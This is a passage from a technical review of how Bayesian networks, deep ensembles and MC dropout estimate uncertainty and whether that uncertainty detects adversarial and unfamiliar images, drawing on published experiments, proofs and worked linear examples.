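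Finally, they attacked both networks with MIM, a gradient attack with momentum that won a competition in 2017. For the HMC network, they drew new weights for every gradient calculation. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| Budget ε | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
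| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

Against the HMC network, the attack did little better than noise, and the network's predictions on the attacked images had high entropy. At the larger budget, the attack almost always made the ordinary network misclassify the image, and that network gave its wrong labels probabilities close to 1.

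The correlation with density is weaker evidence than it looks because every picture on the grid came from the two-dimensional map. The grid therefore shows how uncertainty changes along a surface in a space of 784 pixel values, but not in the hundreds of directions that lead off that surface. Only the MIM attack searched those directions, and later attacks on HMC networks were more successful.

MC dropout did worse. On the original MNIST digits, its uncertainty correlated with HMC's, but it had "holes", regions far from the data where its uncertainty fell to zero while HMC's did not. Gal and Smith used these holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker queries the model at each grid point, picks the points that are farthest from any training image but have low uncertainty, and decodes them. Of the garbage images made this way, 76% got a label with a probability above 0.9, compared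 with 60% for a gradient attack, although the sample was only 15 images.

An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks covered some of the holes. MIM changed 37% of a single dropout network's labels and 26% of the ensemble's with a budget of 0.1, and 91% and 79% with a budget of 0.175. On photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information detected attacked images with an AUROC of 63% for one dropout network and 77% for five. The ensemble did clearly better, but it was still far from behaving as the theorem assumes.

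### Errors on the manifold

The main evidence for errors on the manifold comes from a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so a detector based on density cannot distinguish misclassified points from correctly classified ones on the same sphere.

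The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack using a version of PGD that returns the point to its sphere after every step found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. Random points on the sphere are much farther apart. The closest pair among 10,000 of them was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how such high accuracy can coexist with nearby errors. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if every axis ends between the two spheres. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the axes had the wrong length, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. At a random point, the errors from axes that are too long and too short cancel out. An attacker can move the point along axes that are all too long or all too short, so that their errors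 add up.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any model on this dataset. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 divided by 22.4, or about 0.10. The best a model can do is to collect its errors in a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap that holds only 1% of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, where most points are.

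Images need not have this geometry. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images and is an average of 6.59 away from the digits. The errors of a real network with a similar error rate were only 1.3 away. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be far from most digits. The sphere results therefore prove that adversarial examples can lie on a manifold, but not that accurate image classifiers must have them.

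Gal and Smith replied that the network on the spheres lacks their first condition. The true label doesn't change when the spheres rotate, but nothing in an ordinary network makes its output invariant to rotation. A network with that invariance built in could learn the whole problem from one point on each sphere. They compared four idealised models:

| Idealised model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident errors far from the spheres | Answers new points on the spheres |
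|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | Yes |
| Bayesian network | None | None | Rarely |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | None | None | Yes |

The reply is consistent with the theorem, but it is hard to apply to photographs because nobody can list all the changes that leave a photograph's label intact. Gal and Smith suggest judging from test results whether a model has the data's invariances, since a model with no errors at all must have them almost everywhere, and image networks do generalise well. The spheres experiment casts doubt on that inference, because a network with no errors in 20 million tests still lacked the invariance, and the attack found the exceptions that "almost everywhere" allows.

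Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested Bayesian methods on the same problem. They used logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is simple enough to sample accurately from the posterior, with 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. Their attack searched the spheres for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability. They then drew a second set of models and tested them on the points found for the first.

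| Method | Average probability of the right class on new points | Highest probability found for a wrong class | The same points with fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Accurate posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| The same, with a symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |

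The bootstrap ensemble, made up of 1,000 models each trained on a random resample of the data, was almost as wrong and confident as a single model. The errors carried over to a new ensemble, so the attack exploited the training method rather than one particular set of models. With accurate sampling, the average prediction was close to 50:50 at the worst points. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around its peak, gave uncertain predictions everywhere, so it made no confident errors but was useless as a classifier.

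The symmetric prior gave the best results, and with it the attack no longer found any misclassified point. This prior assumes that the weights of all coordinates scatter around a common value, which nudges the model towards a spherical boundary. It is a soft form of the invariance in Gal and Smith's first condition. The experiment supports their theorem, though Bekasov and Murray knew the symmetry in advance and had a model whose features already suited the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) makes a similar case without Bayesian methods. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Connecting all pairs closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore separates the classes almost perfectly from a modest sample.

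### Data that fill only some of the dimensions

Many photographs also differ from the spheres in that their manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) tested what difference this makes by comparing Bayesian networks, deep ensembles, MC dropout, DUQ, SNGP and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

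Their clearest experiment uses clusters of points along a straight line in a plane. The training data determine where a decision boundary has to cross the line but not its angle. Networks with different random starts learn boundaries at different angles, which spread apart on both sides of the line, so the members of an ensemble disagree more as an input moves away from it. Moving an input along the line does not increase disagreement in this way. When Penrod and colleagues shifted points off the line, some of the six methods kept much more of their accuracy than others, while shifts along the line hurt all six to a similar degree.

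When the data were two crescents spanning both dimensions of a plane, the members of an ensemble learned similar boundaries, and only the distance-aware networks, DUQ and SNGP, reliably gave high uncertainty for distant points. On MNIST, where the digits vary along few of the 784 dimensions, all the methods gave high uncertainty for pictures of clothing.

Penrod and colleagues conclude that on low-dimensional data the detection of adversarial inputs is "generally assured", which goes beyond their evidence. They computed the image attacks on a stand-in network trained to imitate the target, and the "attacks" in the line experiment were random shifts. An attacker with access to the ensemble could search for a direction in which all the boundaries tilt the same way. The accuracies on MNIST are also hard to compare, because the Bayesian network kept 90% under perturbations with an average length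 of 2.7, while the ensemble kept 86% under perturbations with an average length of 10.9.

In most of the more recent experiments without an attacker, uncertainty rises as expected. In *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025), epistemic uncertainty was highest about midway between two blended images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that with at most 5,000 training images, Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from a single network. One would expect uncertainty about the weights to matter most when the training set is small.

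But the size of the rise varies a lot. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) measured how widely the sampled functions spread in a regression problem with one input. The spread grew from 0.025 inside the training range to 0.048 outside it for a standard Bayesian network, and from 0.047 to 0.094 for a version with 65% fewer parameters. Both roughly doubled, but the smaller network was about as uncertain inside the range as the standard one was outside it, so a threshold chosen for one network would fail on the other.

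### Confidence of ReLU networks far from the data

The strongest argument against expecting uncertainty to rise comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of networks that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. These units divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, no unit switches between zero and positive output, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

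Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiplied an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$. The point moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so once the ray has left a region it can't return, and because their number is finite, the ray must end up in one region forever. There, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If class $k$ has the largest product $v_k \cdot x$, its softmax probability is

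$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\big(\alpha\,(v_l-v_k)\cdot x + a_l-a_k\big)}$$

Every term $(v_l-v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so the exponentials shrink to zero and the probability approaches 1. With two classes, no constants and a logit difference of 2, the confidence is 88%. At five times the distance, the difference is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The only exception is a region in which two classes have exactly the same $v$, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. With temperature scaling, the probability still approaches 1, but farther out.

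This depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for networks built from radial basis functions (RBFs), whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found a similar contrast between ReLU networks, which gave extreme probabilities away from the data however many training points they had, and a Gaussian process classifier, which stayed near 0.5.

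*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to uncertainty estimates that use several networks. It considers a single feature that increases without limit, as might happen with an unusual measurement in a hospital's patient records. Under mild conditions, the entropy, variance and mutual information of an ensemble or an MC dropout network each settle at a fixed level as the feature grows. That level can be high or low. If three of five networks end up certain of one class and two of the other, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.673 nats, close to the maximum for two classes. If all five end up certain of the same class, it is zero.

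Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move outwards forever and the theorem does not strictly apply. Hein and colleagues measured how much of the effect remains. They scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Their proposed training method lowered this share considerably.

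### Exact inference and the prior

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that replacing an approximate posterior with an exact one would not necessarily fix these failures. Suppose a model class contains just two functions, which differ everywhere. Observations from a small part of the input space are enough to rule one out. The posterior then contains only the other function, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including where nobody has collected data. Bayes' rule was applied correctly, but whether the functions left in the posterior disagree far from the data depends on which functions the prior allowed.

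For neural networks, the architecture largely determines that prior. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference in regression. The kernel describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs covary. In an RBF kernel, this depends only on the distance between the inputs, so a training point has little influence on remote inputs. In a ReLU kernel, it depends on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. For example, a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so a noise-free training point at $x$ also fixes the value at $2x$ and $1000x$, and the posterior has no uncertainty anywhere on the ray from the origin through $x$.

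In their experiments on points from two clusters, the uncertainty of ReLU networks didn't follow the distribution of the data, and finite networks sampled with HMC behaved much like the infinite ones. Other activation functions, such as the cosine, produce kernels closer to the RBF kernel. This agrees with Gal and Smith, who noted that their second condition can't hold for every architecture.

D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off that puts the two conditions of Gal and Smith's theorem in tension. A prior helps a network generalise by making it confident about inputs it hasn't seen. This is useful if the assumption behind the prior is correct. But if an engineer builds rotation invariance into a digit classifier, the classifier labels an upside-down 6 as "6" with full confidence, although it looks like a 9. The condition that gives the ideal model its coverage therefore produces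 confident errors if the assumed invariance is even slightly too broad.

### A cap on confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a modest change prevents confidence from reaching 1. They kept the trained network and replaced only the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution around the trained values. The logit of a two-class problem then has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for each input. The probit approximation gives the averaged probability as

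$$p \approx s\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v}}\right), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A larger variance pulls the probability towards 0.5 without changing the predicted label.

The effect is easiest to see with one input $x$ and a logit whose mean and standard deviation are both $x$. Far from the decision boundary at $x = 0$, the mean and the square root both grow in proportion to $x$, so their ratio approaches $\sqrt{8/\pi}$, about 1.60, and the confidence approaches 0.83.

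*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) later made the variance grow faster by adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units placed farther and farther out. The variance of this process grows with the cube of the distance, so the denominator eventually outgrows the mean. For $C$ classes, the confidence then approaches $1/C$, the confidence of a uniform prediction. The last column of the table adds a variance of $0.01x^3$ to the example.

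| $x$ | Fixed weights | Gaussian last layer | With cubic variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.756 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

At $x = 1$, the Gaussian lowers the confidence only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the cubic term has no visible effect. With the Gaussian, the confidence never falls as $x$ grows. If the training data lie around $x = 1$, a system that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept a point at $x = 10{,}000$ more readily than a point near 1. With the cubic term, the confidence eventually falls, but first rises well above its value at $x = 1$.

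The cap can also be very close to 1. For the last-layer method, the proven bound is

$$s\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the mean weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If the length is 1 and the smallest variance 0.01, the bound is about 0.9999999. The proof covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. On noise images multiplied by 2,000, the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST it stayed at 99.9%, and only versions with a distribution over the weights of all layers brought it down.

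### The thin shell next to the data

Adversarial images lie much closer to the training data than the distances at which these limits apply. Other measurements by Kristiadi and colleagues show that a better limit can make little difference for ordinary images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian last layer raised the AUROC for detecting noise multiplied by 2,000 from 11% to 100%. The AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers, which are real images but still far-OOD, rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

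High confidence close to the data also has a different cause from the one in the ReLU theorem. Hein and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using PGD with a budget of 0.1. The network's average confidence was 95% on unaltered test images and 100% on the attacked ones. Using confidence to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 3%, which means the attacked images almost always had higher confidence than the unaltered ones. The attack moved images a short distance into a region where a wrong class had a large logit, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that move outwards without limit.

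Even if a model's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, it may barely change along such a path. In the Gaussian process with one training point, the variance at distance $d$ is $1-\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. With the distances from the spheres, a new, normal point might be 1.25 from the training point. An engineer who wants to accept it chooses the width $\ell$ so that the variance there is 0.10. An attacker then moves the point by 0.18 at right angles to the line joining it to the training point. The distance grows to 1.263 and the variance to 0.102. Any threshold that rejects the altered point would also reject a large share of normal ones, because the attacker's move is much shorter than the gaps between natural examples.

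Distance in feature space may separate the two better, and Kristiadi and colleagues use it to improve their extension. They acknowledge that the cubic term has minimal effect near the data when it depends only on the pixels, so they also apply it to the hidden layers' outputs. For CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed while accepting 95% of familiar ones fell from 30% to 24%, averaged over five test sets. They tuned this version on blurred noise. Tuning it instead on small ImageNet pictures, which are closer to the training images, improved detection further but made the probabilities on familiar images less accurate. They attribute this to scaling the added variance in each layer by a single number, which can't make the variance large for unfamiliar images while keeping it small for nearby training images.

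## Why do the members of an ensemble agree on wrong answers?

If an attacker finds a perturbation that moves every member of an ensemble towards the same wrong label, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stays low. Such perturbations exist because one computed on a single network often *transfers* to others.

### Features that every member learns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the training data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well, even on new images, but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. Training rewards only correct labels, so networks use these patterns along with visible ones such as wheels. Because the patterns come from the data, networks with different random starts, and even different architectures, tend to learn similar ones. A pixel change that reverses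 a pattern for one network then reverses it for the others.

Measurements of decision boundaries fit this account. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the boundaries of two models were, on average, closer to each other than to the inputs. A perturbation that moves an image across one boundary therefore needs little further change to cross the other.

A change to the input that fools one network can also fool another with different weights. In the mathematical model of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), this always happens when the two networks compute the same function, even if their internal representations differ.

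*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that attacks hardly transfer between networks with different training objectives, such as supervised classification and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. But the members of a standard deep ensemble share a training objective and usually an architecture, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks can transfer strongly between closely related architectures.

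### A linear example

Suppose two linear models each take 1,000 inputs. Their weight vectors have a part in common, with entries of size 0.02, and each model adds an unrelated part of its own. For one input, the logits for the correct class are 2.5 and 1.5. An attacker moves every entry of the input by 0.3 against the sign of its shared weight. This lowers both logits by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.3 = 6$$

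| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of the two models | 2.5 and 1.5 | −3.5 and −4.5 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 8% and 18% | 97% and 99% |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.385 | 0.099 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (nats) | 0.013 | 0.002 |

The average logit falls from +2 to −4, and the ensemble gives the wrong class a probability of 98%. The members' logits still differ by 1, but that difference has less effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the epistemic uncertainty falls. The attacker tried only to change the label, but doing so also lowered the uncertainty.

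The parts that differ between models have little effect on the logits. If each model's own part also has 1,000 entries of size 0.02, with signs unrelated to those of the shared entries, their contributions mostly cancel and typically shift a logit by about 0.2. The logit of a third or tenth model with the same shared part would also shift by about 6. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, changing each input by 0.1 would be enough to produce a shift of that size.

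### Epistemic collapse

Ensemble members can also agree too much when nobody is attacking them. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so large networks should disagree more than small ones, and disagreement should fall as the training set grows. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested both expectations with ensembles of ten networks and with MC dropout, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images.

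On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. For a given training set, the large networks were somewhat more accurate than the small ones. In a separate test, Fellaji and Pennerath trained ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Below about 1,000 images, adding data increased the uncertainty, and uncertainty was about the same for misclassified and correctly classified images.

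Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already averages over many of its own sub-networks. Averaging hides disagreement. If two networks give class A a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the average is 0.5, the same as if all four had given it 0.5.

| How the four networks are compared | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As four separate models | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
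| As two pairs, each averaging a 0.99 and a 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Each pair predicts 0.50, so the pairs agree perfectly. The total uncertainty is unchanged, but the formula now counts all of it as aleatoric.

Kirsch did the same with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, dividing them into groups of two to twelve. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less with each other on pictures of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly fell.

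The idea that a single network contains a hidden ensemble is still a hypothesis. To test it, Kirsch searched one wide MNIST network for ten subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible but still classified the training digits well. These sub-networks had almost the same mutual information as ten separately trained networks of that width. This is consistent with a hidden ensemble, but the subsets were chosen to differ, so the search may have created some of the disagreement. The entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting pictures of clothing than the original network's entropy.

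Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reached a related result by proof. They studied random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer is trained, with more features than training examples. An infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The variance between members therefore measures how far a model of finite width typically is from the infinitely wide one, or how much the prediction would change with more capacity. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input $x$ is

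$$r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h\|^2}{D-N-1}$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process trained on the same data, $\|h\|^2$ measures the complexity of the fitted function, $D$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, going from 2,001 to 11,001 features divides the variance by ten, although nobody has learned anything new about the data. The ranking of inputs stays correct in this special case. With ReLU features, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so the ranking can change too.

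*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which the true epistemic uncertainty is known. The test input's label depends on a hidden bit that the training data contain no information about, so the true value stays at 0.368 nats throughout training. The estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight networks learned to predict 50:50, the best single forecast, so their uncertainty was again counted as aleatoric.

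That result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, unlike the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. Young analysed a closer analogue, linear models with more weights than training examples. In these models, the variance between ensemble members is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the reported uncertainty, even though the data and the fit to them are unchanged.

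### Limits with a small number of models

Part of the collapse follows from the standard formula. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that with a finite number of models, some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values can't occur.

With two models and two classes, aleatoric uncertainty is zero only if both models are completely certain. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero if they agree and 0.693 nats if they disagree. Any value in between requires at least one model to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty, so some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible. With $N$ models, the impossible combinations all have an aleatoric uncertainty of at most $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.139 nats for five models and 0.069 for ten. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact shape of this impossible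 region for two classes, and simulations support it for more.

Confident ensembles sit right at its edge. Suppose five models give class A an average probability of 98%. The epistemic share is largest if four of them are certain of A and the fifth gives it 90%:

- The total uncertainty is 0.098 nats.
- The aleatoric part is the fifth model's entropy divided by five, or 0.065.
- The epistemic part is the remaining 0.033, or 34% of the total.

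With ten models and the same average, the maximum is 49%. Larger networks are usually more confident, so the maximum epistemic share is low for more of their predictions.

Christensen and colleagues then trained image networks with 4 to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three classes from each dataset as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, both kinds of uncertainty fell, but detection of the missing classes improved. The epistemic share dropped to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric score often detected the missing classes better than the epistemic one. The impossible zone can't fully explain the collapse, because it sets a ceiling but doesn't determine how far below it an ensemble falls.

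### Ensembles of graph networks

Collapse also occurs in networks of ordinary size. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as sensors along roads or atoms in a molecule. Each layer combines an item's information with that of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

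In classification, the ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with a gain of about 20% in well-known computer-vision results. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%, and most of it came from a more accurate average prediction. When the test data shifted away from the training data, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%.

In predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39, where lower is better. A baseline that gave the same forecast for every road scored 1.37, and a Gaussian process built on the road map scored 0.98.

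The members had not converged to the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, so they had found different weights for nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues explain this by smoothness. All members fit the labels at the training nodes, and message passing between neighbours keeps predictions from changing abruptly elsewhere. If the fit is exact, the total variance between members over all nodes is at most

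$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

Here $\rho$ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least variation needed to fit the labels, and $\lambda_U$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Members can disagree only to the extent that their predictions vary more than the labels require. The bound doesn't describe training, so it can't explain why a Bayesian graph network beat the constant forecast on the traffic data and the ensemble did not.

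### More members

The simplest remedy is to train more networks. In the experiments by Christensen and colleagues, larger ensembles had a higher epistemic share and detected the missing classes better. But part of the rise in epistemic uncertainty occurs because small ensembles underestimate it. If half of all possible networks were certain of class A and half of class B, the true epistemic uncertainty would be 0.693 nats. Two randomly chosen networks would agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, so the average estimate would be 0.347 nats. With five networks, it would be 0.577. After a correction for this bias, the average epistemic uncertainty was mostly flat as ensemble size increased.

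For graph networks, ten members were hardly better than five. More members give a better estimate of how much networks from this training procedure disagree, but they don't change the procedure. In the linear example, every additional member would have the same shared weights.

Drawing more varied samples may help more. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) found that when a model has more weights than it needs, sampling from the posterior captures some uncertainty that a plain deep ensemble misses.

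### Forced diversity

Another option is to reward disagreement during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested four versions of this reward in a study of nearly 600 ensembles, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

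Large networks are already right and confident about most images. If all members give the correct class a probability near 1, they can disagree more only if at least one of them lowers that probability. A reward for disagreement can't be limited to the images that the ensemble gets wrong, and it mostly increased disagreement on images that a standard ensemble classified correctly. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether rewarding disagreement improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

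*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several other methods meant to make the members vulnerable to different perturbations. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) makes the members differ in the probabilities they assign to labels other than their top choice, and gradient alignment loss (GAL) reduces the overlap between the perturbations that fool them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, proposed a more direct method. It slightly alters a picture of, say, a truck until one member's internal features match those of a frog, and then trains the other members to label that picture "truck". This discourages them from relying on the same delicate patterns. In ensembles of three CIFAR-10 networks, Yang and colleagues measured how often an attack on one member also fooled another:

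| Training method | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% |
| GAL, most similar pair | Over 80% |
| DVERGE | 3–6% |

Even so, they describe the DVERGE ensemble's robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low".

The linear example shows how both results are possible. If two models have unrelated weights of size 0.02, the signs of their weights still match on about half of the 1,000 entries. An attacker who changes only those entries by 0.3 moves both logits by 3, from +2 to −1, and both answers are wrong. With five unrelated models, following the majority sign at each entry moves each logit by about 2.25. An attacker needs a larger budget when the members are diverse, but can still fool them together with access to all of them. Yang and colleagues counted wrong labels and did not measure uncertainty, so their results don't show how much the members disagreed during a successful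 attack.

### Detection after collapse

Lower epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily make detection worse, because the AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs. But a threshold chosen for a small model may accept almost every input when used with a larger one, so engineers have to choose a new one for each model.

In some experiments, but not all, ensembles still tended to be more uncertain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When Kirsch widened networks trained on MNIST, their epistemic uncertainty shrank, but the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly. Fellaji and Pennerath found that large networks trained on many CIFAR-10 images detected house numbers well. Inside the hole, with large networks and few training images, the AUROC fell below 50%, meaning the ensemble tended to be more uncertain about familiar images than about house numbers. The same happened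 with small networks trained on many images, which they could not explain.

Total uncertainty is a sensible alternative when averaging has only moved uncertainty from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part, as in the example with four networks. It protects less well against an attack on shared features. In the linear example, total uncertainty fell by about three quarters, so a system that rejected inputs with high total uncertainty would have accepted the wrong answer more readily than the original correct one.

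## Do attacks aimed only at the label raise the uncertainty?

An attack aimed only at the label can raise or lower the uncertainty, depending largely on how far it pushes an image past the decision boundary. Both outcomes occur in the linear example with two models and 1,000 inputs, where the attacker changed every input by 0.3. The table also includes two smaller changes in the same direction.

| Change to each input | Probability of the wrong class | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
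|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.385 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.385 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 0.099 | 0.002 |

A change of 0.1 moves the input to the decision boundary, where both kinds of uncertainty peak. At 0.2, both are back at their original values, although the answer is now wrong, and at 0.3 both are well below those values. A system that rejects uncertain inputs would catch an attacker who stops at the boundary but miss one who keeps going. Many early experiments used attacks that took a single step or stopped soon after the label changed, and they mostly found that uncertainty rose.

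### The first detection results

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, expected adversarial images to lie off the data manifold, where a Bayesian network should be uncertain. They trained dropout networks on MNIST digits with a new family of losses designed to correct variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. When they attacked the networks using FGSM, total uncertainty rose with the step size. An ordinary network, by contrast, confidently mislabeled a 7 that still looked like a 7.

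Their other attack took up to 40 small steps towards the label "0". The dropout networks remained fairly uncertain, and by the time they became confident, the image looked like a zero. Li and Gal called these results initial. They attributed the rise to epistemic uncertainty, but total uncertainty also peaks at the decision boundary, so the experiment can't show that the images had left the manifold.

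Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST, including MC dropout. They computed FGSM attacks from the average of 100 sampled networks and measured total uncertainty, mutual information and the share of samples that disagreed with the majority label. All three rose as the attack got stronger. Random noise had a similar effect, so they concluded that the networks treat both kinds of change as a move away from the data.

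They tested only FGSM, and the similarity to noise was clearest with a budget of 0.5, which moves each pixel by half the range from black to white. One of the four methods also made highly confident predictions on noise images whose pixels had the same average and spread as MNIST's. If its uncertainty followed distance from the data, it should have been high on those images.

### A detector built on dropout

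Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, turned the idea into a working detector. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and added up the variances of the class probabilities. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, later showed that this sum is the leading term in an expansion of the mutual information:

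$$I(y; w \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_w\big(p_{w,c}\big)$$

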